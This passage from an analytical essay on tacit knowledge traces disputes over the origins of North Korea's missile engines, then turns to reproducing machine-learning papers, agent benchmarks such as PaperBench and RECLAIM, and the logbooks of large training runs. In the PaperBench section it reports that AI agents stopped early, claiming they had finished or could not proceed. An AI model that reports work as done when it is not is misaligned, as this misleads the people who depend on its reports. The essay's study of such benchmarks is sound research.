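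Even an engine with the right dimensions may burn unevenly. Small differences in how the propellants mix can set off pressure waves strong enough to destroy the chamber. Engineers cannot fully predict these waves from drawings, so they test-fire engines, make changes and test again. Soviet engineers fired the RD-250 on the ground 1,860 times over six years, and vibration problems forced them to redesign parts of it. Schiller could find only two ground tests of the North Korean version before it flew.

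Schiller says that nobody has reverse-engineered a rocket engine quickly, even with the original maker's help. American firms never produced the Russian RD-180 despite years of support from its designers, and Pakistan bought the Nodong missile but never made its engine. The American example is imperfect evidence, because a firm that can buy finished engines has less reason to keep trying to make them. But it suggests that the work is hard even with documents and expert help.

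### Doubts about the copied Scud

According to *North Korea's Ballistic Missile Program* (Wertz and Lewis 2013, updated by Lewis in 2024), North Korea obtained two Soviet-made Scud B missiles from Egypt in 1982 or 1983 and reverse-engineered them. It then stretched the design into the Scud C and enlarged the engine for the Nodong. On this account, North Korea learned to build its own missiles by copying the Scud B and then modifying it.

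Schiller and his colleague Robert Schmucker reject almost all of this. Schmucker had argued since 1999 that the missiles came from Russia. Arms Control Wonk's *Schmucker and Schiller on Nork Missiles* (2010) quotes their view that North Korea obtained the missiles there or at least built them with foreign support. They doubt, for several reasons, that the country copied the Scud.

North Korea's early missile exports worked too well for a beginner's product. It sent Iran 90 to 100 Scuds from 1987, and Iran successfully fired at least 77 of them at Iraq. In 2002 a Spanish warship stopped the freighter *So San* on its way to Yemen and found Scuds on board that matched Soviet ones down to the Russian markings and the format of the serial numbers on engine parts. Iraq did try to copy the Scud in the 1980s, but it could not make many of the parts, had to order some from Germany, and ended up with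 components that differed visibly from the originals.

A Scud force also needs much more than missiles. A typical Warsaw Pact brigade with six launchers had over 300 support vehicles, some with complicated test equipment, and the usual story does not explain how North Korea copied those so quickly. Schiller concludes that North Korea never copied the Scud B, because the Soviet Union was retiring thousands of them and supplied as many as North Korea needed. Schiller and Schmucker (2016) similarly trace a longer-range Scud, which North Korea first showed that year, to a large transfer of Soviet technology and know-how in the 1990s.

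Their theory works less well for the Nodong. Arms Control Wonk (2009) objected that there was no convincing evidence that such a missile had existed in the Soviet Union. North Korea had also begun work on the Nodong in the late 1980s, before the Soviet collapse led missile engineers to look for jobs abroad. Schiller answers that the engine looks older than the Scud's, that a Nodong shown in Iran in 1998 had Cyrillic markings, and that a textbook from a course Russian specialists taught in Iran contains a drawing that matches the engine's nozzle and throat. This is good evidence that the engine was Soviet, but it does not show that Soviet engineers designed the whole missile.

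Supporters of home production have another explanation for the shortage of flight tests. They think North Korea was willing to field unreliable missiles after only ground tests and computer simulations. It did this with the Musudan, which proved unreliable. But this does not explain the Scuds that Iran fired, which were reliable. Schiller's case is therefore strongest for the first Scuds. If he is right about them, they are poor evidence that a newcomer can learn to build missiles by taking one apart.

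### Engineers for hire

North Korea tried to recruit specialists as well as acquire hardware. According to one account that Schiller quotes, ten specialists from the Makeyev design bureau, which had designed the Scud and the R-27, made a preliminary visit in the spring of 1992. That October, Russian authorities stopped a much larger group, some with their wives and children, at a Moscow airport before they could fly to Pyongyang. Accounts differ on the date and give numbers from about 20 to 64. The organizer, Anatoly Rubtsov, presented himself as a Russian official but was working for North Korea.

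Nobody outside North Korea knows how many other specialists helped it unnoticed, or what they taught. The designers it is known to have courted came from the bureau that developed the R-27, yet the Musudan, which was based on the R-27, failed more often than North Korea's other missiles. This suggests that experienced people alone were not enough to make the design work reliably.

But there are ways to reconcile the two facts. The Isayev bureau had developed the R-27's engine, so missile designers from Makeyev may have known little about how to manufacture it. The engine was also unusually difficult because Soviet engineers had submerged it in the fuel tank to make the missile short enough for a submarine. Any skill taught in 1992 could have faded in the 24 years between the airport incident and the first launch if nobody was building and firing engines. Schiller himself thinks the Musudan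 may have been North Korea's only truly original programme, because one success in nine is about what he would expect from a first batch of prototypes.

### The RD-250 dispute

The new engine of 2016 started a bigger dispute. In August 2017, the International Institute for Strategic Studies published Michael Elleman's *The secret to North Korea's ICBM success*, which argued that North Korea had obtained the engine from a foreign source, probably within the previous two years.

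Elleman first estimated the thrust of the Hwasong-12's main engine from launch videos. A rising rocket's thrust has to support its weight and accelerate it, so thrust equals mass × (gravity + acceleration). He put the missile's mass at 24 to 25 tonnes and its acceleration at lift-off at 8.5 to 9 m/s², which gives a total thrust of about 46 tonnes. Four small steering engines supplied about 6 tonnes of this, leaving about 40 for the main engine.

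Elleman then looked for known engines with the same thrust, type of propellant and external features. No American, French, Chinese, Japanese, Indian or Iranian engine matched, and the only Soviet one that did was the RD-250. It has two chambers that share one turbopump, and each chamber produces about 40 tonnes of thrust. The Hwasong-12 used only one chamber, so somebody had built a new pump or modified the old one. North Korea had no record of such work, so Elleman inferred that specialists had done it at Energomash in Russia or Yuzhnoye in Ukraine, the two organizations with long experience of the engine. Western experts had told him that a single-chamber version was on display at a university near Yuzhnoye.

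Elleman suspected that criminals rather than governments had supplied the engines. Hundreds of spares were probably stored in poorly guarded warehouses, Yuzhnoye was close to financial collapse, and the engines were small enough to travel by train. He thought it less likely that Russian or Ukrainian engineers had made them in North Korea, because nobody had found a factory for them there.

Elleman told reporters that Ukraine was the most likely source because people had seen the modified version of the engine there. Yuzhmash, the state-owned Ukrainian rocket manufacturer, denied this. Its denial is weak evidence, since underpaid staff could have stolen the engines without the managers knowing. But Elleman's evidence that the engines came from Ukraine was also weak, and he acknowledged that Russia had the same engines.

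According to The Diplomat's *North Korea's New High-Performance Missile Engines* (2017), American intelligence agencies agreed with Elleman that the engine was a single-chamber variant of the RD-250, but thought it had probably not come from a factory in either country. An American official quoted by Wertz and Lewis said that North Korea was "not reliant on imports of engines" and could make them itself. The intelligence behind that judgement remains secret. That week, Joshua Pollack wrote in *How North Korea makes its missiles* that Elleman's analysis and a companion article in the *New York Times* contained crucial mistakes.

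North Korea had probably spent years on the engine before outsiders saw it. Elleman thought that the search for a new engine began in 2016, after the Musudan failed, but the published chronology suggests an earlier start. In 2011, Ukrainian authorities arrested two North Koreans who were seeking classified information about rocket engines from a Yuzhnoye employee. By 2015 there were public reports that North Korea had developed a variant of the RD-250. In 2016 the US Treasury sanctioned Iranian technicians who had travelled to North Korea to work on an "80-ton rocket booster", a figure that matches the thrust of the two-chamber engine. An earlier start leaves more time for development at home, but the work could still have begun with foreign specimens, drawings or advice.

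Schiller agrees with Elleman on the engines' origin, mainly because of the missing ground tests. He thinks North Korea could have hidden a few tests but not several hundred, since satellites watch the test sites. He suspects that foreigners designed the missiles too, because the Hwasong-14 has a larger diameter than the Hwasong-12, which flew first. Engineers developing both at once would normally have kept the same diameter to save on tooling.

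The Hwasong-15's engine could be evidence of either foreign help or North Korean expertise. It has two chambers, like the Soviet RD-250, but they swivel to steer the missile, whereas the RD-250's are fixed, so someone had to redesign the piping between the pump and the chambers. To Schiller, the redesign worked so well on its first flight that it looks like the work of an experienced foreign team. But one would also expect such a redesign if North Korean engineers had learned to modify the engine. RussianSpaceWeb's *The RD-250 engine at the center of an international storm* describes the resemblance to the Soviet engine as superficial and stresses how much effort such a drastic redesign would take.

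### A delivered engine, a taught skill or a skill of their own

If smugglers delivered finished engines, the North Koreans needed only the skill to build a missile around them. That is still more skill than Libya showed with the centrifuges it bought. But a country that buys finished engines depends on the seller for more, and the supply eventually runs out.

Visiting engineers would have left more durable skills, provided their hosts practised what they learned, as the Glasgow physicists did with the sapphire measurement. North Korea would then fit the rule that copiers need contact with people who already have the skill, because the engineers would have brought their tacit knowledge across the border.

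If North Korean engineers developed their version mostly alone, they used far fewer visible tests than Soviet engineers had needed. They had some help from earlier work, such as knowing that this type of engine works and how much thrust to expect. Modern machine tools would also have helped, and North Korea has invested heavily in buying and making computer-controlled ones. These tools can cut a complicated part accurately without a master machinist, but they can't show whether the engine will burn stably.

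North Korea's activity since 2017 suggests that it now makes the engines itself. It tested a larger missile, the Hwasong-17, and in 2023 it made three launches of a satellite rocket that appears to use a cluster of the same engines. The first two launches failed and the third succeeded. If North Korea had been relying on a fixed stock of a few dozen engines, the purchase Elleman had imagined, it would probably have used them more sparingly, although the larger stock of spares he described could have lasted longer. NTI's *North Korea Missile Overview* now describes the programme as almost completely indigenous in materials and expertise. Continued production does not show how it began, and foreign hardware or advice most likely helped local engineers get started.

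In May 2024 North Korea tried to launch a satellite with a new engine that burned kerosene and liquid oxygen, and the rocket failed. 38 North's *Surpass the Cutting Edge* (2024) points out that the March 18 engines could already have powered a whole family of satellite launchers. Schiller had noticed similar jumps between unrelated technologies in earlier decades and took them as a sign of outside supply. But an ambitious programme might also start over to get better performance, and the failure at least shows that the new engine did not arrive as a proven product.

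### Solid fuel and the Hwasong-18

A solid-fuel missile has no pumps or plumbing, and crews do not have to fuel it before launch. But its makers must cast a large block of propellant without flaws that would make it burn unevenly, and experience with liquid engines is of limited help with this.

North Korea's first large solid-fuel missile, the submarine-launched KN-11, puzzled Schiller as much as the liquid engines had. Its motor was about 1.4 metres across, while the largest motor the country was known to have was 0.65 metres across and used a different technology. He knew of only one ground test. He thought North Korea must have needed some foreign help, possibly from China or Pakistan, though he had little direct evidence. The KN-15, a land-launched version, succeeded in both of its first two flights in 2017.

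The argument resumed in 2023 over the Hwasong-18, a solid-fuel intercontinental missile. Theodore Postol, an American weapons expert, claimed that Russia had supplied it. 38 North's *Don't Judge a Book by Its Cover* (2023) replied that the missile is not even nearly identical to a Russian one. The article attributes the Hwasong-18 to North Korean development that drew on Russian technology acquired illicitly since the Soviet collapse.

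Jeffrey Lewis, in *Errors in Analysis of the Hwasong-18*, disputed Postol's claim that the missile appeared suddenly. The early American and Soviet programmes took about three years to go from testing a large solid motor to testing an intercontinental missile. North Korea had tested such a motor by early 2017 and took six years. The case for domestic development is stronger here than for the RD-250, because outsiders could see the smaller missiles that came first. The comparison also suggests that North Korea, a latecomer with access to other countries' technology, went no faster than the pioneers. But the American and Soviet programmes had far more money and industry behind them.

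### Lessons from the war in Ukraine

Russia has fired North Korean missiles at Ukraine since at least December 2023. Most have been KN-23s, short-range solid-fuel missiles comparable to Russia's Iskander. A North Korean unit in Russia probably launched some of them. The war has given North Korea's engineers results on how the missiles perform in conditions they could not create at home.

The first results were poor. Ukrainian prosecutors said that about half of the missiles launched up to late February 2024 went off course and exploded in the air, and a Ukrainian official quoted by Știrile ProTV's *Alarmă în Ucraina* said only about 20 percent hit their targets. Van Diepen (2026), in *The KN-23 Goes to War*, is sceptical about the explosions because all 19 KN-23s that North Korea launched at home between May 2019 and November 2024 apparently flew to impact, and the prosecutors were not missile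 specialists. However, test missiles may be prepared more carefully than those made for a war.

Van Diepen finds the reports of poor accuracy more believable. According to LB.ua's *ЗМІ* (2026), which relays a Kyodo News report, Ukrainian military intelligence put the typical miss at a kilometre or more in 2024 and at 1 to 5 metres by April 2026. Experts told Kyodo that Russia may have improved the missile's inertial navigation, which tracks its position from its own movements. Van Diepen thinks it more likely that Ukrainian jamming had been blocking satellite navigation signals and that Russia showed the North Koreans how to get around it. That would explain such a large improvement without a new guidance system.

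Both explanations rest on figures from Ukraine's wartime government. It has the radar data and the wreckage, but it also has an interest in alarming South Korea and the United States about Russian help. Reports also conflict about whether the KN-23 is still inaccurate. In August 2026, 24 Канал's *Росія випробовує КН-23 від КНДР та вдосконалює їх через неточність* (2026) cited an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War that Russia was still testing and refining the missile because of its inaccuracy.

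If Van Diepen is right about the jamming, the engineers lacked information about the enemy that Russia could have passed on in a document or a piece of equipment. Flights over the sea near Korea would not have revealed it, since nobody there was jamming the missile. He expects that the most important gains came from practice. North Korean crews have watched Russian launch units move, hide and fire while Ukraine tried to destroy them, and have probably done the same themselves. Such experience is hard to get from a manual, although he admits that nobody has yet shown it has improved North Korea's forces.

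Know-how may also have passed from North Korea to Russia. Van Diepen finds it plausible that Russia has used some aspects of KN-23 production to make its own Iskanders, but doubts claims that North Korean technology has helped them get past missile defences. North Korea is still changing the KN-23's design and tested a variant on 20 September 2026. NV's *North Korean KN-23 variant reaches 70 km as missile tests push higher* (2026) reports that analysts link the variant's higher flight path to attempts to evade American-made Patriot interceptors, which Ukraine uses.

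## Reproducing machine-learning results from papers and code

Machine-learning researchers publish papers about their methods and often release their code. Reproducing their results is therefore much like building the TEA laser, which British laboratories failed to do from papers alone. In both cases, people read about something that works elsewhere and try to make it work themselves. Machine-learning replication is easier to study in some ways, because people often need only a computer and can compare their results with the numbers in the paper.

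### 255 papers without the authors' code

Between 2012 and 2017, the computer scientist Edward Raff tried to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers dating from 1984 to 2017. He wrote his own programs, mostly for a software library he had created, and reported the results in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff 2019). He left out any paper whose code he had seen before his own program succeeded. He counted a paper as reproduced if his program confirmed at least three-quarters of its claims, with some leeway on speed. If a paper claimed that a method was 700 times faster, for instance, he accepted 300 times. By this standard he reproduced 162 papers, or 64 percent.

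Help from authors seemed to matter a great deal. Raff wrote to authors about 50 papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 whose authors replied, but only one of the 24 whose authors did not.

This resembles Collins's finding that builders needed contact with someone who had a working laser, but Raff also reproduced 139 of the 205 papers whose authors he never contacted, so most papers required no help from their authors. Some of these described well-known methods that he could also read about in lecture notes. He often wrote to ask about unclear or missing details, so the 50 papers he asked about were probably harder than average. He points out that a reply may also have motivated him to keep trying. Authors who answer questions may also write more careful papers.

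Even if the replies were decisive, they came by email, and an email can contain only what its author can put into words. Whatever Raff learned from them was therefore at most relational tacit knowledge, which the authors could have put in the paper. The Glasgow physicists, by contrast, had to learn by watching Checkhov adjust a clamp.

His recollections of why he failed fit this reading. Some papers used unclear notation or left out a step of the method. Others gave an equation but not its gradient (the formula for how each weight should change), and his own derivation did not produce the same results. Often he believed he had followed the description exactly and that a setting the authors had thought too minor to mention was spoiling the result. He rarely suspected that a result was false. Papers that specified their settings were easier to reproduce, and papers with more equations per page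 were harder.

All this comes from one man's experience with papers that interested him, and the situation it describes has become less common. Whether code had been released made no significant difference to Raff's success, which is unsurprising because he refused to look at it, but most readers today would. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) classified 687 papers from NeurIPS 2025, one of the field's main conferences. About 77 percent came with code, and 33 percent came with code, data and trained weights. Only 13 percent would have to be reimplemented because their authors had released no code.

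### What PPO's code contained and its paper left out

Code can contain important knowledge that a paper lacks. One example is PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a popular method of reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. The network chooses actions, such as the movements of a simulated robot, and receives a numerical reward. Training then makes the actions that earned more reward more likely.

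If one update changes the network too much, it may ruin what the network has already learned. An earlier method, TRPO, limited the size of each update with a costly calculation. PPO's inventors replaced this in 2017 with a simpler rule. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the updated network divided by its probability before the update, and let A measure how much better the action turned out than expected. PPO maximizes the average of

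min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" forces ρ to stay within the given range. If ε is 0.2, making a good action more than 20 percent likelier in one update brings no further gain. Researchers widely believed that this clipping explained why PPO did better than TRPO.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, compared the PPO paper with OpenAI's standard code for it. They found nine additional choices in the code that the paper omitted or barely described. Three of them illustrate the range:

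- *Reward scaling.* The code keeps a running total of rewards in which older rewards count for less, and divides each new reward by the standard deviation of that total. This keeps the numbers in a similar range from one task to another.
- *Learning-rate annealing.* For some tasks, the code gradually reduces the size of the corrections it makes to the weights.
- *Initialization.* The code picks the network's starting weights by a special rule, at a different scale for each layer, instead of using the default.

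To find out how much these choices mattered, the researchers trained networks with PPO and TRPO, with and without the extra choices. The table gives the average reward on three tasks in which a simulated body learns to move. Each figure comes from at least 80 trained networks.

| Method | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the extra choices | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
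| TRPO with the extra choices | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

The extra choices improved PPO by 17 to 20 percent and TRPO by 9 to 76 percent. Without them, PPO was slightly worse than TRPO on one task and moderately better on the other two. Engstrom and colleagues also tried PPO with extra choices but no clipping, and it did about as well as ordinary PPO on two of the three tasks. That comparison somewhat favours the version without clipping, because they searched for the best combination of choices for it but used OpenAI's existing combination for ordinary PPO. The more straightforward comparison, of PPO with and without the extra choices, shows that someone who built PPO from the paper alone would have got a noticeably worse method.

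The programmers made these choices knowingly. Leaving reward scaling out of a paper is probably a case of mismatched salience, since a programmer may regard it as housekeeping while a reader has no reason to think of it. The same goes for initialization, because a reader who finds no mention of the starting weights will use the default. The importance of these choices is closer to unrecognized knowledge, since researchers credited clipping until somebody tested the alternatives.

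The researchers tested four of the choices in all 16 combinations. They found that reward scaling, annealing and initialization were each necessary for the best results, but they did not find the fourth choice, a second use of clipping, necessary. Anyone who copied the code would have copied all four without knowing which helped.

A program has to include every step that the computer carries out, even those that seemed trivial to the programmer, whereas a circuit diagram can leave out something essential, as the Fogbank records did. But the reasons for the steps are not in the program, so anyone who wants to change the method still has to find out which steps the method depends on.

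### PaperBench and its successors

In more recent tests, researchers give papers to AI agents, which are language models that can write code, run it and respond to the results without a person guiding each step. Researchers can give the same paper to many agents under the same conditions and read a full record of what each one did, which nobody could do with laser builders.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could replicate 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference. The agents had to write all the code without looking at the original programs. The researchers ran each agent's program on a fresh computer, and an AI judge marked it against a checklist that one of the paper's authors had helped to write. The checklists contain 8,316 items in total. They give marks for code that looks correct and for experiments that ran, as well as for results that match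 the paper, so an agent can score fairly well without reproducing the main finding.

The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0 percent. Most of the other models often stopped early, reporting that they had finished or could not solve a problem. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2 percent at first and 24.4 percent after the researchers removed the option to stop and changed the instructions.

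Starace and colleagues also recruited eight people who had or were working toward a doctorate in machine learning. On three of the papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4 percent after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6 percent for o1. o1 was ahead at first but hardly improved after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day.

Most of these lost marks should not be attributed to tacit knowledge. Well-trained people also missed more than half of the marks, and 48 hours is a short time for such work. Raff's longest successful attempt took him four and a half years, on and off. The agents and the people also had more than the paper to work from, because the researchers had asked its authors to clarify anything vague and gave everyone the answers. These answers filled many of the gaps that Raff had to write to authors about. PaperBench therefore mainly measures whether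 someone can do the work from a fairly complete description, and is less useful for judging how much papers leave out.

Models have improved a lot since then, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of the field, warns that an older model's score is a poor guide to how a newer one will perform. LLM Stats' *PaperBench*, an online leaderboard, lists 63.5 percent for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. That figure may come from an easier version of the test that grades only the code, on which o1 had already scored 43.4 percent. It therefore does not establish that agents now outperform the doctoral researchers.

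*PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a newer test with tasks from several scientific disciplines, suggests that agents still find it hard to complete tasks fully. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score of any model, 59 percent, but scored above 90 percent on only 13 of 93 tasks. It was better at building and running models than at checking the results.

### With and without the authors' code

The RECLAIM test comes closer to measuring what code adds to a paper. Salunkhe and colleagues chose 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and picked one result from each for agents to reproduce, using whatever the authors had released. The best agent on each group of papers reproduced 41 percent of those that came with code, data and trained weights, 27 percent of those for which it had to train the model itself, and 15 percent of those for which it also had to write the code.

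The pattern is consistent with code containing much that papers omit. But the groups contain different papers, and authors who release everything may also do tidier work or choose methods that are easier to run. Writing a program also takes extra work, even when the paper describes the method perfectly. A cleaner test would give agents the same papers with and without the code.

In RECLAIM, every agent failed on most papers, even when the authors had released everything. The four models tested did not include the strongest of 2026, which would probably do better. Recent models have nearly mastered an older test, CORE-Bench, but its designers selected papers whose code was already known to work. RECLAIM's agents had to install the software and get it running on a computer that seldom matched the authors' own. Released code may depend on a particular version of another program or a particular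 type of chip, much as IBM's programs depended on details of IBM's hardware.

The agents also stopped too soon. Failed attempts used only 29 percent of their allotted computing time on average. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Like the Glasgow physicists before Checkhov's visits, the agents seem to have lacked hardness information, in this case how much checking the work required.

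### Recovering what a paper omits

An agent may be able to work out the missing details without asking anyone. In *What Papers Don't Tell You*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system built to do this and sort the details into Collins's three categories. They call a detail relational if the agent can find it in the code of related papers, somatic if the agent has to run its own program to find it, and collective if the agent has to compare many programs from the same field.

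The researchers tested the system on 40 recent papers about recommending products, analysing data over time and learning from networks. On average, its programs performed within about 10 percent of the original programs, compared with 35 percent for the best earlier system. Each part of the system helped, but running the code helped most. When the researchers removed that ability, the average gap rose to about 50 percent in the two fields where they tried this. Their measure exaggerates the effect somewhat, because a program that fails to run counts as having zero performance, and an agent that cannot run its code will miss many simple errors.

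The borrowed labels do not fit well. Collins's somatic knowledge depends on the human body, whereas the agent reads error messages and corrects its code. The system also writes down the "collective" details as rules that other models can use, which makes them relational in Collins's terms. But the experiment shows that copiers can recover much of what authors leave out by reading related code and by trial and error. This takes far fewer resources in software than in a laser laboratory or a plutonium factory, because a failed attempt uses only computing time and the error message often shows where to look.

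### Hints for making GPT-2 train faster

Another test varies how much the agent is told about an improvement people have already made. It uses a public competition to train GPT-2, a language model OpenAI introduced in 2019, as quickly as possible. Competitors start from open code and must reach a set level of accuracy at predicting web text, using one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Each record-holder publishes the complete training program.

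Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, made 19 tasks from the successive records. An agent received the program that held one record and had to match the next. It might also receive a hint in the form of pseudocode (an outline of the program in simplified code), a description in prose or a short imitation of a scientific paper. The score is the share of the human improvement that the agent recovered:

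(old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

If people had cut the time from 10 minutes to 8, for example, an agent whose program took 9 minutes would score 50 percent.

No agent averaged more than 20 percent without a hint. OpenAI's o3-mini recovered 40 to 43 percent with pseudocode, depending on how it searched for solutions, but only 16 to 26 percent with prose and 12 to 25 percent with the imitation paper. Its best score was 46 percent, with all three. o3-mini did better when the hint was closer to code, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet got its best single-hint result with the imitation paper.

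These agents had a working program and a description of exactly what to change, but they still recovered less than half of the improvement. One record relied on a software feature that was probably too new for the models to know about, and giving them an explanation with examples slightly lowered their scores. The agents lacked the competence to use what they had read. Soler and Zwart's advice to say for whom knowledge is tacit applies here, because a description that is enough for an experienced programmer was not enough for o3-mini.

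Mistakes also accumulated when o3-mini had to build each improvement on its own previous program instead of the human-written one. It recovered about 60 percent of the first improvement, 20 percent of the second and nothing of the third. All the models in the test date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

### Training GPT-2 in under three minutes

Agents struggled to recreate the improvements, but running them became very easy. OpenAI at first withheld some of the information and data behind GPT-2, citing security concerns, and Raff noted in 2019 that outsiders were already trying to reproduce it. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, later published a version of the training code that anyone could use. Training took 45 minutes when the competition began in June 2024. By May 2025 competitors had cut it to under 3 minutes on the same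 kind of machine, according to Zhao and colleagues.

The cost of a run fell from about $12 to less than $1, at the rate of $2 per chip-hour that Salunkhe and colleagues use. These figures exclude the many experiments that people paid for while looking for improvements. The competition also uses the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million weights, and trains it on different text from OpenAI's. A competitor therefore reproduces a model of similar ability, not the original weights.

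Anyone with access to such a machine can now train a small GPT-2 by doing little more than starting a program, without knowing why it is fast. One of the records came entirely from a new version of PyTorch, a free software library for training neural networks, so anyone who installed the update got the improvement without learning anything. PyTorch also computes gradients automatically, which removes one of the reasons Raff gave for failure. He had more success than expected with papers that needed a graphics chip, and suspected that such libraries were why.

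Some of what competitors learned on this small model also works on much larger ones. They invented Muon, a new way of adjusting the weights, which other researchers later found helped train large modern language models. But the competition runs on a single machine, which avoids the problems of making many machines work together. Raff had access to a computing cluster but never managed to reproduce a paper that required one.

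## What large training runs record and what newcomers still had to learn

The finished code for a large training run shows little of what went wrong, so several developers have published logbooks and retrospectives along with their code. Collins wanted experimenters to report how hard a result was to get, and these documents come close to that.

### Interruptions and restarts

In 2022 Meta released the logbook of its attempt to match OpenAI's GPT-3. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (*OPT*, 2022) took most of their settings from OpenAI's paper and trained a model of the same size, 175 billion weights, on 992 chips. Over two months, hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts and probably more than 70 automatic ones, and engineers replaced over 100 machines.

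The loss (the average penalty for wrong predictions) also sometimes shot up and stayed up. The run recovered when the team went back to an earlier saved copy and lowered the learning rate. When the loss diverged, the outputs of the network's last layer tended to grow, and the scaling factor that the software used to stop tiny corrections from rounding to zero tended to crash to zero. The team therefore restarted from copies where the factor was at least 1 and the outputs were about to shrink.

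A reader can follow that rule but cannot reuse the resulting learning rates, because another run will diverge at other points or not at all. Still, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 tasks. OpenAI's paper and two months of repairs were apparently enough to produce a comparable model, without any known help from OpenAI. But Meta had already trained other large language models.

Two years later, Meta's engineers handled failures much better. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days. Of these, 419 were unexpected, and about 78 percent of the unexpected ones came from confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The run used 16,384 chips and stopped unexpectedly about every three hours, yet it spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training. For each thousand chips, hardware problems interrupted Llama 3 about 0.4 times a day, compared with about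 1.8 times for OPT-175B. The comparison is rough, because the chips were newer and the two teams counted differently. Meta had also shortened the time needed to start jobs and save progress, and had built tools to diagnose faults quickly.

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, did better still. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), its software kept 9,600 chips training usefully for 97 percent of a three-month period, despite more than 38,000 detected failures. Smaller teams use simpler methods. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a run on 60 machines with four spares, in which hardware failed almost every week. In Spain, the Salamandra team resubmitted its job by hand after each failure, although *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) notes that the scheduling software could easily have done this.

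Restarting a failed job is now easy to automate, but finding the faulty part is harder. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of 19 large ByteDance jobs in which restarting on the same hardware fixed only 22.7 percent of failures, though the figure was 73 percent in another study of 256 chips. *Minder* (2024) describes network, storage and hardware teams each searching their own records for the cause of a single fault. Someone has to know which team to call and which of its readings to trust, and Sims calls this transactional knowledge.

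### From a weak score to a wrong random seed

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, developed SmolLM3. The model is small, with 3 billion weights, but training it on 11 trillion tokens took 384 chips nearly a month. The company's account, *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), describes the failures as well as the final recipe.

Within hours of the launch, training slowed sharply. The engineers found that shared storage was moving parts of the dataset elsewhere to make room, so they copied all 24 terabytes onto every machine. The slowdowns continued, and the engineers could reproduce them on any single machine they tried, which ruled out faulty hardware. The cause was the program that fed in the data, which built an index that grew with every step. They replaced it with an older program, and the loss became noisier. The noise reminded them of a bug they had found years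 before. The older program read long documents in order, so one bad file could fill a whole batch of training examples. They shuffled the data and started again.

The most damaging fault appeared after two days without problems, at about 1 trillion tokens. The loss was falling and test scores were rising, but SmolLM3 was doing worse than its predecessor, SmolLM2, had done at the same point, even though SmolLM2 had little more than half as many weights. The engineers had tested every change to the architecture and data, so they suspected the training software. The most obvious untested difference was tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's weights between chips. SmolLM3 used it because the model needed two chips, whereas SmolLM2 had fitted on one.

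To check, they trained a model of SmolLM2's size with and without the split. The split version consistently performed worse. They compared the weights and found that both chips had used the same random seed, the number that determines which "random" values a program generates. The two halves of the network had therefore started out correlated instead of independent. The engineers fixed this by adding each chip's number to its seed. They found this fix within a day of noticing the weak scores, then discarded the trillion tokens of training and restarted.

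The error was explicit, since anyone could read it in the code, and the scores of SmolLM2's saved copies were on file. The engineers used judgement when they treated an apparently healthy run as faulty and when they decided which difference to test. They had overlooked tensor parallelism before the launch because their small experiments, which also used it, had given sensible results. They gave up the run as much by calculation as by judgement, because they expected to end up with a model no better than SmolLM2 at almost twice the cost.

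Most of this can be written down. Anyone who uses the corrected software gets the fix, even without knowing about it, and a reader of the playbook knows to compare a new run with an old one. A newcomer with no old run can use the saved copies that some open projects publish. But the playbook cannot list faults that have not yet appeared. It was written by people who had already trained several models, and it says that "each new run finds a fresh way to surprise you".

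Hugging Face concludes, from experience rather than measurement, that people learn training by doing it, and that a team that trains a model every quarter improves much faster than one that does so every year. The company also estimates that two or three people with enough chips could now pretrain a model like Llama 3. Oppenheimer's figure of half a dozen theorists is a reason to be wary of such estimates, and this one leaves out the experiments and everyone who wrote the software or runs the cluster. In *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, Dobson highlights the playbook's figure of more than 160,000 chip-hours for SmolLM3's tests and debugging, over half as much as the final run.

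Even a candid record can mislead. One passage in the playbook prints the settings for long and short runs under each other's headings, an error that a beginner may miss but an experienced reader will see at once.

### A cure that was already in print

Marin, a project led from Stanford, publishes more than a retrospective. Kilaru and Hall (2025), in *Stanford's Marin foundation model*, describe it as an "open lab" that shares its code, data, experiments and training logs. In 2025 the team applied a recipe that had worked for a model with 8 billion weights to one with 32 billion.

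The larger model's loss kept jumping and then recovering. The run was public, and Marin reports that some outsiders said it was doomed, others hedged, and others thought the spikes looked acceptable. The team limited the size of corrections to the weights, then filtered out unusually large ones. They also made the software skip suspicious updates altogether, as suggested by Luca Soldaini of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which develops open models. These measures reduced the spikes but did not eliminate them. After 80,000 steps the run was no longer usable, and two attempts to rescue it failed.

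The team eliminated the spikes with a change to the architecture called QK-Norm. A language model calculates the attention between two tokens by multiplying two lists of numbers, a query and a key. If these numbers grow too large, training can become unstable. QK-Norm rescales both lists before the multiplication. The team added it, continued from the weights at step 80,000, and made up the lost progress within about 10 billion tokens.

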